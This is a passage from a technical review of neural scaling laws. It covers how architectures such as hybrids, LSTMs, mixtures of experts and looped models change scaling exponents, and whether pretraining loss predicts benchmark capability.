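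### Olmo Hybrid and the data coefficient

Merrill, Li and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI tested the exponents more directly in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026). They replaced three of every four attention layers in an existing transformer with Gated DeltaNet layers, which are recurrent layers that can selectively overwrite parts of their state. They trained the hybrid, the transformer and a purely recurrent model at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same text and with the same optimizer settings, and fitted the 2022 formula to each architecture separately. The last column below is calculated from their exponents using the rule for the best split.

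| | α (parameters) | β (data) | Implied exponent γ for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.115 |
| Hybrid | 0.226 | 0.219 | 0.111 |
| Purely recurrent | 0.183 | 0.227 | 0.101 |

The fitted exponents had wide, mostly overlapping uncertainty ranges, and Merrill and colleagues concluded that they were statistically indistinguishable. They then set α and β to 0.22 for all three designs and fitted only the remaining constants. The data coefficient B was 83.7 for the hybrid (95% interval 80.2 to 87.1) and 94.9 for the transformer (88.7 to 102.0). Because the data penalty is B/D^β, the transformer needs (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8, times as many tokens as the hybrid to reach the same penalty. The parameter coefficients hardly differed.

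A much larger run supports a gap of roughly this size. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens, and it reached the same loss on web text as the matching transformer with 35% fewer tokens, a factor of about 1.5. The fitted law predicted a final loss of 2.142, and the actual loss was 2.136.

The case for equal exponents is weaker than the case for a lower coefficient. The second fit assumes equal exponents, so it can't test them. The first fit does test them, but with little power, because the 35 measurements for each architecture came from only seven training runs, each sampled at five points. At 10²² FLOP, the team's projected advantage for the hybrid is 0.042, with an interval that runs from an advantage of 0.14 to a disadvantage of 0.06. That interval is wide enough that the slopes could easily differ by several percent. The team's extension of the skills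 theory does give a reason to expect equal exponents. In that theory, a more capable design learns each skill from fewer examples, but the exponent depends only on the data.

### The LSTM experiment

The clearest case for different slopes comes from comparing transformers with LSTMs, the older design they displaced. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers of 1.6 to 29 million on the same web text with the same tokenizer. To find how the best learning rate changes with size, they tested eight rates at each of 11 widths for each design, using 5% of the full training text, and fitted a rule to the results. They then trained each model on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual amount, so that every run would reach its best trade-off between loss and compute. They subtracted an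 assumed floor of 1.9 from the losses and fitted power laws to the best results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards.

The transformer's fitted exponent was 0.093 and the LSTM's was 0.067. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The exponents account for the widening gap. Going from 3.4 to 2.5 takes the transformer (3.4/2.5)^(1/0.093), or 27, times as much compute, and takes the LSTM (3.4/2.5)^(1/0.067), or 98, times as much. The LSTM's increase is 3.6 times the transformer's, close to the 3.7-fold growth in the gap from 7.9 to 29.

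Other changes seemed to improve efficiency only by a constant factor. Replacing the AdamW optimizer with the older stochastic gradient descent made a small transformer need about 1.67 times as much compute, but left the slope almost unchanged. The team also built a "retro" transformer, undoing four later refinements to its activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. The gains from those refinements, measured one at a time, multiply to 3.55 times, but together the refinements gave a gain of only 1.33 times. The retro model's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093.

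It is fairly certain that the transformer has the steeper slope. A 2021 study of speech models by Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol also found that transformers scaled more steeply than LSTMs. Extending the fitted curves to 2017 levels of compute gives a gap of about 77 times. Gundlach and colleagues cite two earlier estimates, one of 60 times and one of 20 to 50 times at around 10¹⁹ FLOP.

The size of the difference is much less certain, because these are very weak models. The thresholds correspond to total losses of 5.3 and 4.4, whereas Chinchilla's was around 2. The largest LSTM had a single layer 384 units wide, and its vocabulary table took up 50,257 × 384, or 19.3 million, of its 20.5 million parameters. The measured slope therefore mostly reflects a widening vocabulary table attached to a small recurrent network, and a much larger LSTM would use its compute quite differently. Training also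 carried error signals back through only 32 tokens at a time, which may have kept the LSTM from learning longer dependencies. The team did try to find a stronger LSTM. Two layers did worse than one at every size, with a shallower slope, but removing dropout, a standard safeguard against memorizing, improved the loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

Extrapolation magnifies any remaining error. The team estimated that all the innovations they considered gave a total gain of 3,360 times at 2023 levels of compute. When they changed the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860 times.

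### Steepening the transformer itself

The newest evidence concerns changes within the transformer family. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) at New York University and Q Labs divided a transformer into opening, core and closing sections and tested three changes. A boundary operator rescales the running state between sections and adds back the opening section's output. Growth starts training with a shallow model and deepens it partway through by copying the core layers. Recursion, or looping, runs the core layers repeatedly.

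Each variant was trained at budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, after its learning rate, split between parameters and tokens, and other settings were tuned separately for each variant. The table gives each variant's compute multiplier over a standard transformer.

| Change | At 10¹⁸ FLOP | At 10²⁰ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper shape | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Boundary operator | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Deeper shape and boundary operator | 1.19 | 1.34 |
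| Deeper shape, boundary operator and growth | 1.30 | 1.55 |

The deeper shape gives a constant gain, while the boundary operator and growth give gains that widen with scale. Sharing weights between passes carries a nearly constant penalty of 6 to 8% without growth and 14 to 16% with it, so on fresh text recursion changes the constant but not the slope. On repeated text, however, with models trained for ten passes over 100 million tokens, the best number of loops rose from about one to about seven as compute grew.

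Chen and colleagues attribute the steeper slopes to less wasted depth. Compute-optimal models get deeper as the budget rises, and in a standard transformer each extra layer changes the running state by a smaller fraction. The boundary operator restores the later layers' influence, and growth avoids spending compute on deep layers early in training, when the model may not need them. When they scaled only width and kept depth fixed, the boundary operator's advantage became a constant factor, which fits this account well.

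The effect is small compared with the LSTM result. A multiplier that rises from 1.30 to 1.55 over two factors of ten grows by about 9% per factor of ten, which by the formula above means an exponent about 4% steeper. Gundlach and colleagues measured almost the same difference between their retro and modern transformers, 0.089 versus 0.093, and treated it as no difference. The two teams disagree more about how to describe a 4% difference than about the evidence.

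Either description can be reasonable, depending on the range of compute. A 4% steeper exponent adds about 10% to the multiplier over a tenfold increase in compute and about 55% over a 100,000-fold increase. A developer extrapolating from a pilot run a tenth the size of the final one can therefore ignore it. The gap between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's is too large to ignore, because it would widen the multiplier by about 1.9 times over a tenfold increase and 25 times over a 100,000-fold increase.

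Chen and colleagues also tested the extrapolation by training a grown model of 7.4 billion parameters with 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, eight times the largest budget in their fit. Its loss was 0.03 below the forecast. They estimate its multiplier at that budget as 1.8 and project 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP. The run confirms that the grown model's loss keeps falling beyond the fitted range, but they didn't train a standard transformer with the same compute, so the 1.8 depends on the standard transformer's extrapolated curve. The 0.03 error also matters, because on the constants from the 2022 law, a transformer at this budget would need about 1.4 times the compute to lower its loss by that much.

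### False slopes and hidden ones

Published exponents vary more within one architecture than between architectures. For transformers, the fits discussed so far give compute exponents of 0.093, 0.115, 0.155 and 0.178, depending on the text, the tokenizer, the range of sizes and the fitting method. Only comparisons within a single study, on the same text, give much evidence about architecture, and even these can be misleading.

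Measured slopes can depend on tuning. When Chen and colleagues gave the transformer with a boundary operator the same settings as the standard transformer, its loss at one size rose by 0.0078 and its steeper slope disappeared. Shared settings may also have affected the studies that reported parallel curves. Merrill and colleagues used the same optimizer settings for all their designs, and Beck and colleagues adjusted learning rates within one general recipe that they had derived from an earlier xLSTM model. Shared settings can hide a real difference in slope if the best settings change with size differently for different designs.

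Tuning can also create a difference in slope. In the dispute over the 2020 law, mistakes that mainly hurt small models moved the exponent for model size from about 0.5 to more than 0.8. If the standard settings suit one architecture less and less well as it grows, the settings rather than the architecture will flatten its curve. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the LSTM, noting that they found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs and that the field took years to learn how to scale transformers. Tay and colleagues' lowest slopes are doubtful for the same reason, since the team found some designs hard to scale up at all.

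A narrow range of budgets makes these errors harder to see. The only evidence that the boundary operator has a steeper slope is that its multiplier rises from 1.12 to 1.25 between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP. With the 2022 constants, that rise lowers the loss by about 0.015 at the upper end, so an error of 0.0078 at one end of the range would account for half of it. The conclusion therefore depends on the team's careful tuning, and a replication by another group would be more useful than tests of more architectures.

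The assumed floor can also affect the measured slope. Gundlach and colleagues varied theirs from 1.6 to 2.2 and found little change in the exponents, because their models' reducible losses were so large. When losses are closer to the floor, assuming that two designs have the same floor can produce a false slope. Suppose two designs both have an exponent of 0.15 and a starting reducible loss of 0.60, but their true floors are 1.80 and 1.85. With 100 times the compute, their losses fall to 2.10 and 2.15. Subtracting 1.80 from both gives a measured exponent of 0.15 for the first and 0.134 for the second, a slope 11% shallower.

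Comparing designs at equal loss avoids part of the problem. Two models that reach a loss of 2.4 on the same text perform equally well whatever the floor is, so the multiplier between them can be calculated without assuming a value for the floor. Chen and colleagues calculated their measured multipliers this way, by interpolating between neighbouring runs. However, a multiplier that rises with scale could still reflect either a steeper slope or a lower floor. The two look much alike over the measured range, but far beyond it, a design with a higher floor can never reach losses below that floor, whereas one with a shallower slope can reach them using increasing amounts of compute.

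### Designs that nobody scales

A design gets into a comparison at 7 billion parameters only after smaller versions of it have done well, and by then developers have dropped the designs whose curves flattened. If a design has an exponent of 0.08 against a transformer's 0.10, each tenfold increase in its compute raises the ratio of its compute to that of an equally good transformer by a factor of 1.6. After three such increases, the ratio is four times larger. Few people would keep paying for such a design. Beck's team built a 7-billion-parameter xLSTM before measuring xLSTM's scaling law, and several companies had trained hybrids with billions of parameters before the Olmo study.

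Studies that included designs the field later abandoned, such as the LSTM, the Performer and ALBERT, found large differences in slope, while studies limited to competitive designs found small ones. The finding that architectures share an exponent therefore depends partly on which architectures people kept.

Selection probably doesn't explain all of the agreement. A design with a slope 5% shallower than the transformer's loses only about 12% in compute for each tenfold increase, which developers could easily overlook or accept in exchange for lower running costs. If selection were the only cause, the surviving designs' slopes should vary by at least 5%. The free fits for Olmo Hybrid put its slope within about 4% of the transformer's, and the xLSTM fits are consistent with no difference. Something the designs have in common, most plausibly the text they learn from, also seems to keep their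 slopes similar.

The same filter also works against designs that start badly but improve quickly, and Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that ordinary testing would reject methods that would win at large scale. A small pilot would have favoured the steeper variants that Chen's team found, because all of them were already ahead of the standard transformer at 10¹⁸ FLOP. With the exponents of 0.10 and 0.12 from the example above, a steeper design that needed three times the compute to match its competitor at pilot scale would draw level only at more than 700 times the pilot's budget. None of these teams scaled such a design that far.

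## Architectures that separate memory from compute

Most scaling laws describe a model's size with a single number. That is enough for a dense transformer because it uses all of its parameters on every token, so doubling the stored parameters doubles the compute per token. This relationship doesn't hold for mixtures of experts, looped models or recurrent networks, and each needs an extra variable in its scaling law.

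### Active and total parameters

The experts in a mixture are usually alternative versions of the feed-forward block, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, give the two parameter counts for models with B layers, width d, a vocabulary of v tokens and E experts per layer, of which a router picks one for each token:

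Active parameters = 2dv + 13Bd²

Total parameters = 2dv + (4 + 9E)Bd²

The 2dv covers the vocabulary tables, and attention takes 4Bd². Each expert takes another 9Bd², and only one is active.

The team trained more than 280 models with up to 32 experts. For any given number of experts, their law has the same form as the 2022 formula, with active parameters in place of N:

L = c + m/N_act^μ + n/D^ν

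The coefficients m and n vary as powers of E, the number of experts, and the exponents μ and ν vary with its logarithm. The formula uses an adjusted value of E that levels off, because very large numbers of experts bring diminishing returns. The floor c is the same for every model.

An earlier law, from Aidan Clark and colleagues in 2022, assumed a fixed amount of training data and implied that experts help only up to a certain model size. Ludziejewski and colleagues let the amount of data vary and found that more experts always lowered the loss for a given compute budget, as long as the active model was also smaller and trained on more tokens. At 10²⁰ FLOP, their best dense model has 1.7 billion parameters and is trained on 9.7 billion tokens. With 32 experts, the best model has 0.67 billion active parameters and is trained on 24.9 billion tokens.

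### When sparsity changes the exponent

The fitted constants show how sparsity affects the slope. The last column below comes from applying the rule for the best split to the other two columns.

| Experts | Exponent for active parameters | Exponent for tokens | Implied exponent for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 0.182 | 0.197 | 0.094 |
| 4 | 0.173 | 0.219 | 0.097 |
| 32 | 0.156 | 0.265 | 0.098 |

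The two separate exponents change a lot, but in opposite directions, so the compute exponent rises by only 4%. Most of the gain is a constant factor. With these constants, a model with 32 experts has a compute multiplier over a dense model of about 2.9 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 3.4 at 10²² FLOP, though 10²² FLOP is beyond the fitted range.

Chen and colleagues at Meta fitted a law of the same form to their own models, and the separate exponents changed in the opposite directions. As the number of experts increases from 1 to 16, the exponent for active parameters rises from 0.20 to 0.23 and the exponent for tokens falls from 0.73 to 0.53. The compute exponent again rises only slightly, from 0.156 to 0.160. The separate exponents therefore don't transfer well to other groups' models, but the effect on the compute exponent is small in both studies.

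There is also a theoretical argument for a constant factor. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, derives an upper limit on a sparse model's error. Like the dimension theory of loss curves, it assumes that the data vary in only a limited number of directions. The limit has three parts:

- a penalty for too few active parameters, with the same exponent as for a dense network
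- a penalty for too little data, which is the number of active parameters divided by the number of training examples
- a routing penalty, which grows with the logarithm of the number of experts and shrinks in proportion to the number of examples

The routing penalty is negligible when data is plentiful, and the scaling exponents of dense models still hold. When data is scarce, the penalty dominates and the error limit follows a different slope.

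This is a worst-case guarantee, so real models can do better, and some did. In small experiments, adding experts raised the loss up to a ratio of eight stored experts per active one, and lowered it beyond that. With four experts active, going from 16 to 64 stored experts cut the loss from 2.73 to 2.37. The theory does not explain this improvement, so the fitted exponents are better evidence than the theory that sparsity mainly changes the constant.

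Developers can also vary the size of each expert. At a granularity of 8, each expert is an eighth of the usual size and the router picks eight of them. *The power of fine-grained experts* (2025) illustrates the benefit with a model that has to handle three topics in three languages. With one expert per token it needs nine experts, one for each combination, but with two per token it needs only six, three for topics and three for languages. Jakub Krajewski and colleagues put granularity G into a law in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024):

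L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

Finer experts shrink the model-size penalty, but never below a/N^α, and they don't change the exponents α and β. In practice, a granularity of 8 worked best, because at 16 the routing overhead outweighed the gain.

*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), a Tencent study of 446 experiments, also found that the best share of active parameters falls as the total number of parameters grows. A developer who lowers the share accordingly moves to a slightly better scaling curve with each increase in scale, so the overall trend will look steeper than the curve for any fixed share.

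### A dense and a sparse model side by side

One of the dense models that Ludziejewski and colleagues trained has 26 layers and a width of 1,664. The table compares it with two sparse models, one with the same compute per token and one with about the same memory for weights. All three use 7.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of training compute, and their losses come from the fitted law.

| | Dense | 4 experts, same compute per token | 4 experts, same weight memory |
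|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 1.10 billion | 1.10 billion | 0.43 billion |
| Total parameters | 1.10 billion | 3.05 billion | 1.07 billion |
| Memory for weights, at 16 bits each | 2.2 GB | 6.1 GB | 2.1 GB |
| Working state for 8,192 tokens | 1.4 GB | 1.4 GB | 0.7 GB |
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 12 billion | 31 billion |
| Predicted loss | 2.619 | 2.581 | 2.601 |

The sparse model has a loss 0.038 lower than the dense model with the same compute per token, and the dense model would need about 1.4 times as many tokens to match it. However, the sparse model needs nearly three times as much memory for its weights.

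The last column is more surprising, because that model beats the dense one without using more memory. It uses 61% less compute per token, so it can process 2.6 times as many tokens with the same total compute. Ludziejewski and colleagues trained models of about these sizes, and the sparse ones reached a lower loss.

The advantage disappears once the compute budget is large relative to the memory. According to the law, the best model for a 24 GB graphics card has 16 experts at 10²¹ FLOP and 4 at 10²², but is dense at 10²³ because the memory is then best used by making every parameter active.

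### Looped models

For looped models, it is hard to decide how much each extra pass should count in a scaling law. *Parcae* counted every pass as a full new set of layers. Kristian Schwethelm and colleagues (2026) found that r passes through a block are worth only r^0.46 separate blocks, so a second pass takes as much compute as a new block but adds 38% as much value.

Chen and colleagues fitted a third version to more than 1,000 loss measurements. Their law replaces active parameters with an effective number:

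N_eff = N_act + K₁ × N_loop × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/K₂))

N_loop is the number of active parameters in the repeated block, and R is the number of passes. K₁ caps the total gain, and K₂ sets how many passes it takes to approach the cap. Both grow as the share of active parameters, m, falls, with K₁ = 0.368 × m^(−0.329) and K₂ = 1.40 × m^(−0.329). N_eff then replaces N_act in the mixture-of-experts law. With one pass, the extra term is zero, which leaves the ordinary sparse law. With one pass and one expert, the law reduces to the dense formula.

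The constants give these gains, as a share of the repeated block's parameters:

| Passes | All parameters active | One in eight active |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| No limit | 0.37 | 0.73 |

Looping therefore takes a lot of compute to increase capacity. It is worthwhile when memory is scarce, or when a small model has already seen so much text that more tokens hardly help. With 5 × 10²¹ FLOP and 3 GB for weights, the law predicts that the best model has 1.0 billion active parameters, 8 experts and two passes. With the same compute and 10 GB, the best model has 1.6 billion active parameters, 16 experts and no looping.

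Sparsity raises the cap modestly because the router can send a token to different experts on each pass. With 8 experts, a token reached 1.7 times as many different experts over eight passes as in one.

On a set of 14 benchmarks, sparse models with 0.3 billion active parameters and at least 8 experts beat a dense model with 1.0 billion, at the same training compute. Looping mostly helped with reasoning, where models matched others with twice as many total parameters. The largest comparison used about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP per model. A looped mixture of experts with 1.3 billion total parameters competed against an unlooped one with 2.9 billion:

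| | Looped, five passes | Unlooped |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) | 31.8 | 29.8 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 41.2 | 42.9 |
| General-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 27.0 | 39.8 |
| Average of all 14 benchmarks | 46.9 | 50.2 |

The looped model used 1.8 times as much compute to answer. The extra passes made up for having fewer parameters when the model had to reason, but not when it had to recall facts, which a model has to store somewhere.

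*SMELT* (Shaowen Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared looped and unlooped models with the same compute, parameter count and working-state size. The looped models ran the middle half of their layers twice, with a narrower width to keep compute constant and more experts to restore the parameter count. They needed 7 to 10% less compute than the unlooped ones at 10²⁰ FLOP and 15 to 18% less at 10²¹. Their performance also improved faster with compute (a fitted exponent of 0.250 against 0.237). The New York University study of recursion instead found a nearly constant penalty for sharing weights, but it used dense models, which could not add experts to compensate.

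The best number of passes depends on the recipe. Three and four passes did worse than two in the *SMELT* experiments, but *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) reached five passes with a lower loss at equal training compute. It gave each pass its own router and fed the original input back in on every pass. Chen's caps probably depend on the recipe too.

### The size of the carried state

Scaling analyses of recurrent models can also include the size of their state, which is the information they carry from token to token. Poli and colleagues call this "state-optimal" scaling. For models at their compute-optimal size, they found that perplexity fell as total state size to the power −0.28, so doubling the state went with 18% lower perplexity. The exponent was the same for every type of architecture, and only the height of the curve differed. They counted a transformer's store of earlier tokens as its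 state, measured at a length of about 8,000 tokens. The relation doesn't show that a larger state causes the improvement, since bigger models have bigger states anyway, but it does mean that a design with a smaller state can reach the same perplexity by using more training compute. When they optimized their hybrids for small state size as well as compute, the best share of attention layers fell from 25% to 10%.

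Tests of exact recall isolate the effect of the state. The model reads a list of random key-value pairs, then must give the value for one of the keys. A transformer can look back at the list. Linear attention, a recurrent relative of ordinary attention, multiplies each key by its value and adds the result to a fixed-size table. Multiplying the table by a key returns the matching value plus interference from the other pairs, and this interference grows with the number of pairs.

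Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, found that Mamba learns essentially the same method. They also proved that, however it is trained, any recurrent model with a fixed-size state needs a state size proportional to the number of facts it must recall and to the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

Real models store far less than their state could hold in principle. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) found that a model could store about one key-value pair per 32 numbers of state with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, and one per 36 with 32,768. At 16 bits per number, 36 numbers hold 576 bits, while identifying one value among 16,384 takes 14. Increasing the parameter count from 0.27 to 4.4 million with the state size fixed made little difference, so state size is a separate resource from parameters.

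Results also depend on training. Plain linear attention did badly with only 16 pairs in *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026), but it was among the best recurrent designs in Lindqvist and Orvieto's experiments. Ordinary attention was nearly perfect in both.

Lindqvist and Orvieto also trained language models with about 340 million parameters on ordinary text. On most tokens, the four linear designs were within 0.04 of the transformer's loss. The gap was 0.12 to 0.22 on the second word of a rare pair that had already appeared in the text. It widened to between 0.52 and 0.85 when a rare word reappeared after the same preceding word at least 512 tokens later. Rare repeated pairs made up 1.7% of tokens, so they add at most 0.004 to the average loss, too little to notice on a scaling curve.

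Much of this gap comes from training, not from the size of the state. A pretrained linear model asked to copy a passage of 2,048 tokens got 56% of the tokens right, while the transformer got 95%. After further training on copying, the linear model got 99.8% right on passages twice as long. Repeating sentences in the training text and giving more weight to tokens that depend on distant context closed the long-distance gap on rare pairs but made general text prediction slightly worse.

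### Tests outside the fitted range

Ludziejewski and colleagues checked their mixture-of-experts law on the 30 runs with the lowest loss, which they had left out of the fit. The typical error was 0.004 and the largest was 0.018. They also used those runs to choose between candidate sets of constants, so the test was not fully independent. Their largest runs took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a millionth as much as the largest known training run.

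The looped law has had a cleaner test. For dense looped models, Chen and colleagues fitted all three ways of counting passes to models with up to 8 passes, then predicted the loss at 16. The typical error was 0.009 for the capped formula, 0.031 for the power law and 0.257 for full credit. The capped formula also did best on a larger model and on more training tokens, and the sparse version did best on an unseen number of experts. None of these tests went much beyond twice the fitted range. For *SMELT*, Wang and colleagues projected a saving of about 20% at 10²² FLOP, but for two of their three sparsity levels the uncertainty interval runs from zero to around 50%.

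The recall law for recurrent models has been tested furthest beyond the data it was fitted to. Lindqvist and Orvieto fitted it to states of at most 4,096 numbers, then predicted that one layer of a full language model, with a state about 30 times larger, could hold roughly 3,600 pairs. They trained two such layers on lists of 4,096 pairs, and the layers recalled 3,442 and 3,018. These layers were trained only on recall, and the law does not predict loss on ordinary text. The only available prediction of that loss comes from the −0.28 relation, which Poli and colleagues describe as a coarse estimate.

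## Whether loss predicts capability

Every scaling law discussed so far predicts loss. People who plan around AI usually want to know what the next model will be able to do, so they reason that if training compute predicts loss and loss predicts ability, then training compute predicts ability.

Compute predicts loss well for a single model design trained on one kind of text, where a careful forecast can land within 1% of the final loss. Researchers have tested much less whether loss predicts capability. For compute to predict capability across architectures, the same curve would have to convert loss into capability even when a developer changes the architecture, the training text or the post-training. If that curve is steep, a 1% error in the forecast loss could become a large error in the forecast capability.

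### From one loss to another

A model's loss on web text can indicate its grasp of science or common sense only if it moves together with its loss on questions about those subjects. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 6,000 checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training. The checkpoints came from Llama and GPT models, which are transformers, and from Mamba, a state-space model. The team measured each checkpoint's loss on web text and on ten sets of questions, basing the question loss only on the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

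If both losses follow power laws in compute, the relation between them has a definite shape. Suppose the loss on web text is L₁ = E₁ + a × C^(−α) and the loss on the questions is L₂ = E₂ + b × C^(−β). Solving the first equation for C and putting the result into the second gives

L₂ = E₂ + K × (L₁ − E₁)^κ, where κ = β/α and K = b/a^κ

The equation no longer contains compute. A design that needs a third of the compute for the same result lowers a and b but leaves K and κ unchanged, so it follows the same curve but reaches each point with less compute. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.3, κ is 1.5, and halving the reducible loss on web text removes about 65% of the reducible loss on the questions.

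David Brandfonbrener and colleagues proposed this formula in 2024 and tested it on one architecture. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that it fitted all their designs, then changed one ingredient at a time to see what moved the curve. Changing the pretraining text moved it a lot, and changing the tokenizer moved it moderately. Even two nearly identical tokenizers gave different curves because they treated the markers at the start and end of a text differently. Swapping Llama for Mamba hardly moved the curve, and model size, context length and optimizer settings made no visible difference.

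The conversion from one loss to another stays much more accurate when the architecture changes than when the text changes. This helps anyone comparing a transformer with a hybrid trained on the same data. It is less useful for predicting the next frontier model, because developers keep changing their training text and may need a new curve each time.

The team's argument that other architectures are unlikely to behave differently seems too confident. The team's own models had about 420 million parameters and were trained on at most 8.4 billion tokens. Tay and colleagues, using a different training procedure, found designs with the same pretraining loss that scored 20 points apart on reading and reasoning tests. An average over question sets can also miss a narrow weakness. Lindqvist and Orvieto measured poor recall in linear attention, but it affected too few tokens to show up in overall loss.

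The training procedure may also affect how loss relates to capability. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues, in which gradually deepening a model during training markedly changed how perplexity translated into accuracy. This kind of growth also steepened the transformer's scaling curve in the New York University experiments. A developer who adopts it to lower the loss may therefore need a new curve for converting loss into accuracy.

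### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

A model's loss on the right answer can fall without its accuracy improving. Mamba's loss on two of the question sets, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, followed the power law as closely as the rest, but Mamba never did better than chance on either. On a question with four options, a model might raise the probability of the right answer from 1% to 2% while the probability of the most likely wrong answer rises from 3% to 4%. Its loss on the right answer falls by 0.69, but it still picks the wrong one.

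In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to a more dramatic version of this gap. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' scores. On arithmetic problems with few digits, GPT-3 models stayed near zero across several factors of ten in compute, then jumped at 13 billion parameters, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models jumped only at 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ FLOP. These jumps seriously challenged the second premise, since the loss had been falling smoothly.

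In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that most of the jumps came from the scoring. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One gave credit only for an exactly correct answer, and the other only when the model ranked the right option first. When the three rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many changes would correct its answer, the improvement was gradual. Wei's team had already suggested that exact matching might hide steady progress.

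The arithmetic behind the objection is simple. A model that samples its answer token by token produces exactly the right n tokens with probability

P = e^(−nℓ)

where ℓ is its average loss on the tokens of that answer. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.90, ℓ is 0.105, and a 20-token answer comes out right 12% of the time. At 0.99, ℓ is 0.010 and the success rate is 82%.

| Probability of each correct token | 5-token answer | 20-token answer | 100-token answer |
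|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Suppose the error on each token starts at 40% and halves with every tenfold increase in compute. The success rate on 20-token answers then goes from 0.004% to 1%, 12%, 36% and 60%. On a test of 200 questions, the first model would get nothing right and the second about two. A plot of the scores would show a flat line followed by a steep climb, although the error had been shrinking at a constant rate.

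This explanation covers many of the reported jumps but probably not all of them. In later experiments, models stayed at the level of random guessing on certain tasks until their pretraining loss fell below a specific value, even with smooth scoring rules. The same experiments gave some support to the second premise, because transformers of different sizes, trained on different amounts of the same text with the same tokenizer, did equally well on a range of tasks if their pretraining losses were equal. The skills theory of scaling predicts both findings.

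Even where the scoring rule explains a jump in performance, the explanation is of limited help to forecasters. People who want a working program or a valid proof care about the all-or-nothing score. To predict that score from a smoother measure, forecasters need to think of the task beforehand, measure how the error on it falls with scale, and know roughly how long a correct answer is.

### Forecasting benchmark scores from compute

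Some researchers fit benchmark scores directly to compute, without using loss. David Owen of Epoch AI did this in 2024 with eleven model families that spanned five orders of magnitude in training compute. When he extrapolated to ten times more compute, his forecasts of the average score on a hard subset of BIG-Bench were off by 6 percentage points on average. His forecasts for individual tasks were off by 18 points, which was still better than chance.

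Averages are easier to forecast for the same reason that loss is smooth. If a hundred tasks each improve steeply, but start to do so at different amounts of compute, their average rises steadily. A forecast of the average can therefore be good even when nobody can tell which tasks the next model will master. Someone worried about one dangerous skill needs the forecast for that skill, where the error was three times as large.

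OpenAI had registered a similar forecast for GPT-4 before training finished. It predicted the model's pass rate on a set of short programming problems, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI fitted the average logarithm of the pass rate. By the formula above, the logarithm of an exact-match score is −nℓ, which is linear in loss, so a steep climb in the score becomes much easier to extrapolate. The forecast did well after OpenAI excluded the 15 hardest problems. OpenAI also described a reasoning test on which larger models had done steadily worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted this reversal.

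In published data on how task performance scales, only 39% of cases show a predictable relation, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment can completely change the pattern. This is compatible with Owen's finding that average performance across tasks is predictable, while performance on individual tasks is much less so.

Forecasting became harder once models started acting as agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods. Some predict a benchmark score directly from compute or the model's release date. Others first predict a general measure of strength, such as an Elo rating based on people's choices between two models' answers, and then convert it into a benchmark score. According to Apollo Research's summary, the team forecast scores on software, cybersecurity and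 research-engineering tasks by predicting Elo from release date and then the score from Elo.

A forecast from the release date doesn't use either premise. It extends the combined effect of compute, better methods and post-training, and will go wrong if that combination changes. The team also had to publish separate forecasts for agents with little work put into their prompts and tools and for agents that had been carefully optimized. The same model, with the same loss, can therefore get quite different scores depending on how much work went into the agent.

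### Pachocki's case for loss

The post in which Pachocki proposed loss as a shared measure gives figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all on one fixed snapshot of company code, as Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki pairs levels of loss with abilities:

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | What Pachocki associates with it |
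|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Productive use of step-by-step written reasoning |
| 2026 models | below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A 2026 model | about 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |

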